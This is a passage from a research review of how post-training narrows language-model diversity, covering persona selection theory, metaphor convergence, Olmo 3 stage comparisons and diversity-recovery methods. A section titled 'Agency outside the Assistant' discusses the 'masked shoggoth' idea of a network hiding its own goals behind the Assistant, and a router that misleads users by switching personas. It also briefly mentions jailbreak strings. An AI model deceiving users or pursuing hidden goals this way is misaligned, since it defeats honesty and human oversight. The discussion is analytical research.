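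Wolf and colleagues extend the result, under further assumptions, to models with a fixed instruction at the start of every conversation. The instruction shifts the starting odds, but a long enough prompt can still overcome it. They also report preliminary signs, from tests on Llama models, that RLHF makes unwanted behaviours easier to distinguish from the rest. In the example, tuning might lower the blunt persona's starting weight while making each blunt sentence stronger evidence for it. If each sentence favoured that persona by 5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, five sentences would raise its weight from 1% to 97%.

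### Where the mixture argument may fail

One can write any distribution as a mixture of two components, so that step assumes nothing. The substantive assumption is that the components stay separable, meaning that each new sentence from P₁ must on average favour P₁ by at least some fixed amount, however long the context already is. Some of Wolf and colleagues' results, including the one about fixed instructions, also require a limit on how much the evidence varies between sentences.

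Our blunt persona could easily fail to meet the first condition. A tactful assistant sometimes has to quote a rude film character or edit an angry letter, so after two blunt sentences the tactful component may also predict a third, which would then be weak evidence for the blunt persona. If the five sentences favour the blunt persona by factors of 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1, its share reaches only about 11%. Chat formats also label each turn, so a blunt sentence from the user is mainly evidence about the user. A model may have learned that rude users receive especially polite answers, in which case such a sentence would lower the odds of the blunt persona.

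The argument also holds only if the model updates by Bayes' rule. An exact mixture does this automatically, because the rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. A neural network does so only approximately, and preference tuning and RLVR reward good answers rather than accurate prediction. The tuned models that Sorensen and colleagues tested often made worse use of examples in the prompt than their base models did, which is consistent with updating too little.

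G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, looked for such updating in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model answered a question about looking at the stars in the voices of a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. G. then measured how improbable each answer was to the model under a generic assistant prompt and under the matching role prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times as high under the assistant prompt, but the gap had narrowed by token 80. This narrowing is consistent with a gradual shift of weight from the Assistant to the role being played, but also with simple imitation of the preceding style. The test was also small, with only one question and three roles.

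A larger experiment only partly fits the simple Bayesian picture. G. had the same model write one-sentence summaries of news articles as 22 personas. The model then judged, as each persona and as the plain Assistant, whether it had written each summary. As the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 to the pirate's. If personas were equals, the pirate's judgment of a dragon's summary should depend on how well the pirate and the dragon each predict that summary. For the most distinctive characters, this kind of comparison did not predict the model's judgments, but comparing the judging persona with the Assistant worked better. When G. tried 22 other personas in the Assistant's place, the Assistant still ranked among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive judges.

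G. speculates that a prompt creates a persona as an offset from the Assistant, so the Assistant is the only alternative reachable from every persona. If this is right, the other personas survive tuning as variations on the Assistant, which is a weaker kind of survival than if the model were a mixture of independent characters. Correlations from one model can't establish this explanation.

### Whether tuning only reweights what was there

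On the strictest reading, fine-tuning only conditions the base model on new evidence. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong, and one of their experiments shows why. They wrote a user message that gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, stopped the message just before the result, and had the model continue it. One task was among those the model most prefers, and the other was a harmful request. The model wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the set-up, the base model typically split its probability about evenly between the two results.

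The text was the user's, so a pure simulator had no reason to favour the Assistant's wishes. One explanation that Marks and colleagues consider is "persona leakage", in which tuning strengthens the Assistant's traits in everything the model writes, perhaps in every character it plays. Leakage could narrow the range the model expresses when prompted without removing any persona. For example, the model could still play a pirate on request, but the pirate would be more considerate than before tuning.

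Tuning may also build internal representations that the base model lacked. Marks and colleagues accept that it does, but cite a study in which such features made up under 1% of the total. Many of these relate to refusals, false information or the markers of the chat format. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) also suggests that tuning adds little, in this case for emotion. Classifiers detected emotional content as accurately from the internal states of base models as from those of tuned ones, and tuning rearranged the encoding without creating it.

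But the number of features is a poor measure of their influence, since a single new feature for refusal could affect thousands of replies. Marks and colleagues also warn of a streetlight effect. If inherited representations are easier to interpret than new ones, researchers will mostly find inherited ones. The evidence on skills is also divided. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

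### Agency outside the Assistant

Even a perfect description of the Assistant might not predict everything the system does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end is the "masked shoggoth", a network that has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

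Their intermediate case is a router, a simple mechanism that switches personas. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, neither character lies, because Bob really doesn't know, but the system still misleads its user in a way that studying either character alone would not reveal.

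Marks and colleagues argue against the shoggoth view by pointing to what tuned models write outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a bare request for a poem about cats, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook's file data, as a base model might, and showed no sign of a hidden agenda. They also argue that adapting an existing persona is the easiest way for training to produce a good assistant, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into wings and flippers. But they grant that reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it has in game-playing programs, and that much more of it could make their model less accurate. Their impression that this had not happened during 2025 is based on experience, not measurement. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* credits the theory with some successful predictions but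 calls it an incomplete model of current and future AI behaviour, and a risky basis for making superintelligence safe.

### Errors that no character would make

Tuned models have made mistakes that seem out of character for anyone, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare these to errors that appear in a story because its author doesn't know better. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have meant the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. Either way, the error doesn't mean that the character is a front for something else. They make a similar argument about the strange strings of text that can make a model comply with harmful requests, comparing their use to getting the author drunk.

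The reply is convincing for counting letters, because the network itself may lack the skill, but less so for another example from Marks and colleagues. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, answered that it was not, and then apologised and reversed itself. The network could plainly do the sum. Marks and colleagues suggest that it was combining two incompatible beliefs, that the Assistant knows the answer and that the Assistant says no to simple sums that look like trick questions. They may be right, but a theory that can attribute any odd behaviour to a poor portrayal of the Assistant is hard to refute. They acknowledge that it is often difficult to tell whether a behaviour supports their theory.

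### A character or a self-model

In an exchange on Twitter, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that Claude "realizes" the Assistant rather than role-playing it. Jack Lindsey, one of the three originators of the persona selection model, asked whether a model that writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript would also be realizing Kennedy. If not, something must distinguish the Assistant from Kennedy, and Lindsey considers it an empirical question whether tuning does so.

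*Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, a reply to that exchange, argues that the Assistant differs from other personas because its self-image fits what the model encounters in the world. A model that believes it is Kennedy can't telephone his wife or sign a cheque, and it writes fluently in programming languages he never saw. A model that believes it is an AI assistant finds the users and the Python interpreter it expects. Developers can choose many of the Assistant's traits, but the model also has evidence about what it is from pretraining text about language models, from the results of its actions during reinforcement learning, and perhaps from its own internal states. This evidence favours an accurate self-model, which need not match any personality in the original set.

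*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides some support for this view. It found that tuned models implicitly recognise when a text is their own output, and then write markedly less varied continuations. G. and Lindsey interpret this as a shift from simulating a character towards being one. It may also mean that some of the variety lost from default output is a reaction to the model's own text rather than a shortage of alternatives.

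A commenter on *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* objected that none of this has to count against the other personas. A model could correctly represent itself as a language model with a certain default character and still simulate Kennedy, who, if rational, would find a Python interpreter very strange. The two positions differ most over long tasks, because fixing software contradicts the Kennedy persona at every step, whereas talking only about 1962 never does. If the self-modelling account is right, the model should maintain requested personas well in conversation but gradually return to the Assistant once it has to use tools.

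## The view that the narrowing is already in the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the base model already leans heavily towards a few ideas, and that tuning reveals and amplifies this convergence but does not introduce it. The previous two views instead treat the base model as varied and ask what tuning does to that variety. If Fortier, Chen and West are right, a better tuning method would do little to restore variety.

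Most of the researchers' evidence concerns metaphors. When a user asks for a metaphor about time, tuned models usually write that time is a river, and the researchers tried to find out when in training that habit arises.

### Similarity after each training stage

The first experiment used 100 open-ended prompts known to produce similar answers. Fortier and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt after each tuning stage and averaged the cosine similarity of all pairs. Cosine similarity measures how close two answers are in meaning, and equals 1 when their vectors point in the same direction.

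| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The prompts with the most uniform answers after one training stage were largely the same after the next, with rank correlations between 0.870 and 0.994. The researchers conclude that convergence is well established before preference tuning begins. But they left base models out of this comparison because an untuned model needs special prompting to answer at all, so the figures can't show whether SFT created the convergence or revealed it.

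Similarity scores also need a point of reference. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured how similar two answers are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, using the same method of representing meaning and 50 prompts from the same collection. Answers to one prompt share a topic, a language and often a length, which is enough to make them score as similar.

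By that standard, Tülu 3 8B had hardly converged after SFT, and nearly all of its excess similarity appeared during DPO. Olmo 3 fits the argument better. The reference level is rough, since it comes from a pool of 43 models and varies by prompt, but it makes "already established after SFT" doubtful for Tülu 3.

### Teaching only the format

To see what SFT itself contributes, Fortier and colleagues trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general instruction examples and 30 metaphors. They used the metaphors to teach the format "[topic] is a [image]", and chose ones without the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images they were looking for.

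The trained model still used some metaphors much more than others. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow, language to a map and hope to a compass. On average, the most common metaphor made up 39% of the 100 for each topic. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 lowered this share to 28% but didn't change which metaphors were most common.

The added data never paired time with rivers, so the pairing almost certainly came from pretraining. A small weakness of the test is that Claude wrote the 30 example metaphors, so the model may have learned some of a tuned model's preferences from them along with the format.

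The preference for rivers may not be a fault, either. Schaeffer and colleagues found the image in 80.5% of 750 time metaphors from 15 models, but they note that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The models may have collapsed, or they may be reproducing human usage faithfully. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but did not use the submissions, because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Time was also an extreme choice of topic, as it produced less varied answers within a single model than any of the other eleven topics they tested.

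### Injecting an image

The injection experiment added one metaphor per topic to the training data. Fortier and colleagues then asked for metaphors with the same prompt used in training. When the added metaphor used the image the model already produced most often, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, the share reached only 1% to 12%. The model did not pick up food images at all. After training on a metaphor that called time a sandwich, it still wrote about rivers 48% of the time and never about sandwiches.

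But the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the researchers put five to seven copies of it into the data. Tuning can therefore introduce convergence, although a single copy was not enough to do so.

A simple calculation suggests that the same process could produce both results. In a version of the experiment that updated all the model's parameters, one example raised the river's share from 57% to 90%, which multiplies its odds by about 6.8. Suppose that every copy of any example has this effect on its image:

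| Starting share | After one copy | After five copies |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 12% | 99.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 59% |

The last two starting shares are invented, and real training won't multiply the odds so neatly. But an image with a probability of 0.07% has only about a 7% chance of appearing in 100 metaphors, so one copy may have amplified the sandwich as strongly as the river without anyone seeing it. The base model gave the sandwich some probability from the start, so tuning could never "introduce" it in the literal sense of adding it to the model's support, the set of outputs with nonzero probability.

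Other work also suggests that repetition matters more than plausibility. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, inserted one odd text into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches. After learning that people associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model wrote that polluted water can be vermilion. Across 1,320 texts, the less likely a keyword was before training on the text, the more it spread to other contexts.

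This result is less contradictory than it seems, because Sun and colleagues measured the relative increase in a word's probability, and a rare word has more room to rise. Their text also made up an eighth of each batch, while the single sandwich example shared its batch with 63 others. An earlier study, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), found that models learn unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones but eventually learn them.

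Fortier and colleagues consider even one copy a strong test, since models converge on many outputs that never appear in their tuning data. That is reasonable for rivers, though the injections cover only one 8B model and five topics. The reasoning is much weaker for the Assistant's manner, which developers repeat across a whole SFT dataset. For Olmo 2 7B and 13B, that dataset contained 939,104 prompts, according to the developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

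### Prompting a base model into convergence

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers did no tuning. Fortier and colleagues had three base models complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The completions were varied and often messy, with images ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." was placed before the sentence, 87% of Llama 3.1 8B's completions used a river, while 85% of Olmo 3 7B's and 76% of Qwen3 8B's used a thief. Completions on other topics converged less, and for nostalgia the most common image never exceeded 31%.

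A base model can evidently be as repetitive as a tuned one, but how repetitive it is depends on the context. When the researchers instead showed Llama three well-known metaphors before asking about time, it chose a river in 82% of its answers, because another cliché is a good prediction after a list of clichés. With three less conventional examples, it chose a river in only 27%, and most of the remaining answers were spread over 26 other images.

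Llama's most common metaphors also changed with tuning. The base version, prompted as an assistant, most often compared language to a bridge and nostalgia to a time machine, while the version trained on the metaphor format most often compared them to a map and a photograph. The two versions had the same most common metaphor for only two of the five topics. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several competing preferences and that different tuning data may expose different ones. If so, tuning partly determines which preferences appear.

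These base models may also reflect more than ordinary text. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3's later pretraining data included instruction data, with 1.1% coming from the SFT set for Tülu 3 and another 5% from Flan, an older instruction dataset. Some of the convergence that appears to come from ordinary text may therefore come from tuning data included in pretraining. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar of Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge.

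### Randomness crystallization

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, make a related argument about random choices. They compare tuning to the freezing of a liquid around a seed crystal. They tested Olmo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B, before tuning and after each stage of it, on 15 tasks that included picking a digit, rolling a die and naming a prime number below 50. They started each reply with one of 100 phrases, some formal ("According to my calculations, the number is") and others in the style of a text message or a pirate.

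The base models' preferences depended on the opening phrase. With one phrase they strongly favoured the digit 7, and with another they favoured 1. After SFT the phrase made almost no difference. Samanta and colleagues then identified the base-model distribution closest to the one that all the phrases now produced, which they called the seed. By the end of tuning, the probability on the seed's most likely answers had risen to about 1.43 times its original level in Olmo 2 and 1.28 times in Tülu 3. Choosing a number from 1 to 500 was an exception, which the researchers attribute to the large number of possible answers.

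Samanta and colleagues also found a seed from one family's base model whose distribution resembled the one the other family's tuned model settled on. They present this as a prediction, but it is one only in a weak sense, because they picked the seed by comparing 100 candidates with the tuned model's answers. The tuning pipelines weren't independent either. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes a process that follows the Tülu 3 recipe and adapts its SFT data, and this shared data may have led both tuned models to the same numbers.

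In the study, the pirate and formal-speaker personas could prefer different numbers before SFT, and afterwards they preferred the same one. The surviving preference may come from pretraining, but the others disappeared during tuning, so the study does not show that the narrowing was already in the base model.

### Where the options come from and what removes them

Fortier and colleagues did not trace the favourite images to pretraining text, and a preliminary check suggested that frequency in the corpus alone does not predict them. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) had more control over the pretraining data because they trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematics datasets. The solutions in each dataset had a recognisable format. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and the models quickly converged on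 one format.

Tuning didn't always favor the format a model used most at the start. One model began with 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another, and ended up using the second almost exclusively. Doubling the amount of the first format in pretraining made the model converge on that format instead, even though solutions in it were less accurate at the start. With the same data, a model with 150 million parameters settled on code, while one with a billion settled on ordinary language. A KL penalty ten times as strong preserved some of the minority format. In these experiments, the formats came from pretraining, but the narrowing happened during tuning.

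Tuning can also reverse a model's default. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, and did this for both sides of six values. The trained side became the default every time, even when the starting model had leaned the other way.

The training also reduced the models' prompted range, making them worse at answering from the opposite side on request. In most of these failures, the model could no longer tell which answer matched the requested side, and further training on that skill alone reversed much of the loss. Both answers were reasonable, and the starting models could already give them. The result is therefore evidence against a fixed default, but not evidence that tuning can create a perspective the model lacked.

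Pretraining does not seem to determine how varied a model's answers are, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports survey experiments in which, for three of four tuned models, two answers from the same model were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as two people's answers. Enough training on human responses brought all four models close to the human level. Karouzos and colleagues likewise found that the composition of the tuning data affected how Olmo 3 narrowed.

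### Favourite ideas and favourite speakers

The frequency of river metaphors in a model's output cannot distinguish a model that has lost its other personas from one whose personas all favor the same metaphor. If a base model is a mixture of personas, that frequency depends on both how common each persona is and how often each one uses the metaphor. Suppose an assistant persona uses it 87% of the time and three other personas use it 20% of the time. If all four are equally common, the metaphor appears in 37% of the output. If tuning raises the assistant's share to 97%, the metaphor appears in 85%, even though each persona uses it as often as before. But the metaphor would also appear in 85% of the output if all four personas remained equally common and each used it 85% of the time.

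The effect of "Sure! Happy to help." fits the idea that the phrase selects an assistant-like speaker with narrow tastes. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some support from model internals, tracing the Assistant mainly to helpful human personas already in base models. On this reading, Fortier and colleagues agree with the persona selection model that the Assistant's habits come from pretraining, and with the collapse view that tuning magnifies small preferences into large ones.

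Unlike supporters of the collapse view, proponents of this view deny that tuning is the original source of the preferences. They also doubt that changes made after pretraining can do much about them, but their evidence for this claim is the weakest. Even changing the prompt has some effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the classifiable metaphors fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

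## Which training stages remove variety and whether it can be recovered

Karouzos and colleagues compared variety across 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, taken from different stages of tuning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed the most variety on average, though the amount differed between training branches. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model removed very little.

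Tuning may make a persona unlikely without removing it from the model, in which case the right prompt or sampling method should bring it back. If tuning has destroyed the persona, the model would have to relearn it.

### Three routes from one base model

The 13 models are the base model and the models trained from it in three branches. The Think branch produces a reasoning model through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct branch uses the same three stages to produce a model that answers directly, but its SFT data come from more sources and leave out the reasoning. The six models in the RL-Zero branch skip SFT and DPO.

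Each model answered prompts from 15 tasks, which included summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and removed any written reasoning before scoring, so the results cover only the final answers. They measured lexical, semantic and logical variety, and also used the Vendi Score.

The table shows how much semantic variety each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

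| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The losses were especially large on PRISM, a collection of prompts about value-laden topics. There, the Think branch had lost 75% of the base model's semantic variety after SFT and 78% by the end of tuning. By the Vendi Score, 16 answers from the base model were equivalent to 4.6 distinct answers, while 16 from the final Think model were equivalent to 1.6. The lexical score, however, rose from 0.24 to 0.74.

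The two tuned branches differed on the logical measure. Think's answers to PRISM still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed (a score of 1.04), while Instruct's score fell to 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflect several real points of view or a single incoherent one.

The sampling settings don't explain the losses. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, which lowered the base model's semantic variety by about 11% compared with its recommended settings. If anything, the comparison slightly understates how much variety tuning removed.

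### How far the study separates data from method

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to their training data. Think learned to imitate answers from only two teachers, while Instruct's answers came from a wider range of sources and were more varied. This explanation is plausible, but the study only partly isolates the effect of the data, because no model was trained on the Instruct data alone. The Instruct branch began its SFT from the Think branch's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model, so its 38% loss is the net result of a 62% loss in the first round of SFT and a partial recovery in the second.

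The DPO losses, 4% for the Think model and 23% for the Instruct model, are also poor estimates of what DPO does in general. When DPO began, the Think model had 38% of the base model's variety left and the Instruct model had 62%, and the two were trained on different preference pairs. The averages hide some odd reversals too. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised the Instruct model's variety by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

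The argument that reward maximisation concentrates probability depends on unequal rewards, and automatic checks reward all correct answers equally. RL-Zero's 93% therefore doesn't necessarily contradict it, even though Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used no KL penalty. Some of the variety probably also survived because the RL-Zero runs changed the model little compared with full tuning. The six RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

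Another model family also lost most of its variety at SFT. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) tested the 70B Tülu 3 on continuing poems after each training stage. Semantic diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so SFT removed about 54% of the base model's variety and DPO another 22%. This result covers only one task, but it makes it less likely that the large SFT loss is peculiar to Olmo's two teachers.

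### Removed errors and lost alternatives

Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic variety on six tasks with checkable answers, both across all 16 answers and across only the correct ones, to separate the removal of errors from real narrowing.

Suppose a base model has a variety score of 0.30 across all its answers and 0.20 across the correct ones, and tuning lowers both scores to 0.10. Variety has fallen by 0.20 overall but by only 0.10 among correct answers, so half of the loss is narrowing and the other half comes from removing errors.

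The share of the loss that Karouzos and colleagues classify as narrowing depends heavily on the task. It is 83% on IFEval, which tests whether replies obey checkable instructions about things like format. It is 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP (a set of short programming problems), and under 10% for HumanEval (another programming test).

The figure for MBPP is doubtful. In the same paper's scores, Think's variety fell from 0.291 to 0.089 across all MBPP answers and from 0.196 to 0.064 across correct ones, which would make narrowing's share of the loss about 65%. The same calculation gives 95% for IFEval. Narrowing accounts for most of the IFEval loss on either calculation, but it could account for more or less than half of the MBPP loss.

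HumanEval seems to show a clearer contrast, but that comparison is also flawed. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the base model solved only 14% of the problems at least once, so its variety among correct answers is measured on a small and probably easy subset. The tuned models' scores cover nearly the whole test.

Narrowing among correct answers makes sampling several answers less useful. On algebra problems, RL-Zero-Math and a version of Think that answered without reasoning were both right about 49% of the time, but RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were about twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised RL-Zero-Math's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the Think version's by 7.

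This analysis doesn't work for PRISM or stories, which have no correct answers. The judge model preferred Think's PRISM answers to the base model's in 94% of comparisons, so some of the variety lost on PRISM was surely bad text. But answers can improve without all 16 making the same points.

### Larger models narrow more

Larger models seem to be less varied after tuning than smaller ones, even though they have learned about more kinds of people and stories. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, with 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight attributes of every story, such as its main character, location and genre, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels.

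Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger tuned models wrote less varied ones, so the gap between base and tuned models widened with size. Asking for several stories in one conversation made the tuned models' stories more varied but didn't close the gap. With this method, variety no longer fell with size in the tuned Llama models, but it still did in the Qwen models.

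Springer and colleagues think larger models narrow more because they fit the tuning data more closely. Among models they tuned themselves, those that fit held-out tuning data more closely had less variety, and adding SFT examples reduced variety further. Both results support the idea that SFT transfers the narrowness of its data to the model. They don't show that SFT alone causes the trend in the official Qwen and Llama models, which also went through preference tuning.

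### Recovery without changing the weights

If variety returns without any change to the tuned model's weights, tuning had not destroyed it. A failed attempt to recover variety is harder to interpret, because a different prompt might have worked.

Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the Think models' written reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. On PRISM, the final model's semantic score rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model. On GSM8K, the semantic score hardly changed, but accuracy fell by 18 percentage points.

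On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarise, suppressing reasoning doubled the variety score from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. This contradicts their conclusion that suppressing reasoning never restores variety. But the summaries also got much worse, and the share that a judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38% to 12.5%. Much of the recovered variety may have come from bad summaries. One intervention is also not enough to support their broader claim that nothing done at inference can fix the collapse.

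Verbalized Sampling has been more successful. The user asks for, for example, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and can also ask for unlikely ones, with probabilities below 10%. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any request, and that the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a spread of them rather than one particular joke.

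Verbalized Sampling increased the diversity of creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time. On poems, it raised the diversity of the DPO-trained Tülu model from 10.8% to about 30%, or two-thirds of the base model's level. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones, which fits the results on model size, since larger tuned models have more variety to recover. Zhang and colleagues also gave models descriptions of real participants in conversations about giving to charity and had the models play them. With Verbalized Sampling, the distribution of simulated donations came closer to that of the real donations.

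The probabilities may not contribute much. In *Verbalized Sampling*, people rated the diversity of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, a plain list scored 2.93 and a list with probabilities scored 3.01. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on simple questions with many valid answers and found that it did no better overall than asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers, adding probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage of the valid answers from 93% to 87% in one prompt format and raised it from 76% to 78% in another.

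Asking for a list of answers increases variety because the earlier answers are in the model's context, so it can avoid repeating them. This increase is good evidence that the alternatives survived tuning, but asking for a list doesn't change how varied the model's answers are by default. Someone who asks for one joke in each of five separate conversations may still get the same joke five times.

The probabilities are also weaker evidence than they seem. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for US states with probabilities, its figures closely matched how often each state appears in a pretraining corpus. But when it was asked for a single state, it mostly named one of a few, such as California and Texas. The model can evidently estimate how common the states are in text, but it can do this without tending to name them in those proportions.

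Another approach uses the base model alongside the tuned one. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. Ten answers from the base model fell into an average of 8.13 groups with different meanings, compared with 2.58 for the tuned model. But the base model's answers received an average quality score of 1.28 from a reward model, compared with 7.62 for the tuned model's.

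BACo has a base model and its tuned version write each answer together, with a simple rule determining which model chooses each token. One rule uses the base model when its most likely next token has a probability below a threshold, since several continuations are then plausible, and the tuned model otherwise. Raising the threshold gives the base model more of the text. Another rule leaves punctuation and function words such as "and" to the tuned model. The best combination of rules improved diversity and quality jointly by 21.3% over the strongest alternatives that also needed no training.

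BACo shows that variety and quality are more compatible than the output of the base or tuned model alone suggests. The base model supplies the unusual choices, so BACo can't show that the tuned model kept its variety. The method also requires access to the base model, which many companies don't release.

### Recovery by further training

The Instruct branch of Olmo 3 is an accidental test of whether further training can restore variety, because its SFT started from a model whose outputs had already narrowed. On TruthfulQA, the semantic score fell from 0.353 in the base model to 0.119 after the Think SFT, then rose to 0.327 after the Instruct SFT. Variety among correct answers to algebra problems also fell from 0.119 to 0.051 and recovered to 0.110, so the recovery wasn't just a return of errors. On PRISM, however, the score rose only from 0.100 to 0.141.

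Variety lost in SFT can therefore return, at least on some tasks. But the second round used about 2.2 million examples, enough to teach a model new answers as well as bring back old ones.

Spectrum Tuning provides a better-controlled test. Sorensen and colleagues assembled more than 90 tasks that each have many valid outputs, such as different people's opinions, poems in a given format and draws from a random distribution. A training sequence usually starts with a description of the task, followed by many outputs in random order. The model makes one pass through the data and is trained to predict only the outputs. It has only the description when it predicts the first output, so the best prediction spreads probability over everything that fits. As it predicts later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones to infer their distribution.

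They tested the method on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and in one comparison they started from the instruction-tuned weights instead of the base weights. The first two results columns show the number of distinct valid answers in 100 samples. The last column shows the distance from a target distribution, such as a population's opinions, so lower is better.

| Model | Answers, with a description only | Answers, with a description and three examples | Distance from target |
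|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 | 0.083 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 20.7 | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning from base weights | 36.7 | 49.2 | 0.069 |
| Spectrum Tuning from instruction-tuned weights | 33.4 | 45.2 | 0.069 |

The base model does badly without examples because most of its answers are invalid. In the last two rows, starting from instruction-tuned weights reduced the number of answers covered by only about 10% and did not increase the distance from the target. This suggests that instruction tuning had not destroyed the ability to cover many answers. The test tasks came from different sources than the training tasks, so the models hadn't memorised the answers.

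This suggests that tuning mostly makes variety unlikely, though training on the 38,800 sequences could also have rebuilt a general ability to vary answers. But models trained with this method perform only about as well as base models on general tests, and usually worse than instruction-tuned ones.

Mode-conditioned reinforcement learning is meant to avoid that drawback by letting the user switch variety on. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a version called MoDA, which tells the model which of six numbered roles to play. The numbers have no meaning at first. All six roles answer the same prompt, and each answer earns one reward for its quality and another for how much its meaning differs from the most similar of the other five. The second reward applies only if the answer passes a quality threshold, which depends on how well the original model answered that prompt. Penalties discourage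 tricks such as switching language or writing excessively long answers.

When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different answers, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. The trained model had a semantic diversity score of 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best model trained with DivPO, a version of DPO that rewards diversity. Its average accuracy on general tests was 10.3 percentage points higher than the original model's. Without a role number, the trained model returns to its standard behaviour.

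A role number works much like a request for a persona, but the model learns during training what each number should mean. MoDA is therefore weak evidence about the personas that existed before tuning, but it shows that reinforcement learning can reward several ways of answering at once if the objective is designed to do so. *PRISM* (2026), a training method unrelated to the PRISM prompts, also lets users control variety. Reinforcement learning keeps more variety in mathematics and programming when it starts from a model trained this way than when it starts from one trained with ordinary SFT.

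The method that Springer and colleagues propose is designed to prevent the loss in the first place. They treat each response as the result of two choices, what to say and how to say it:

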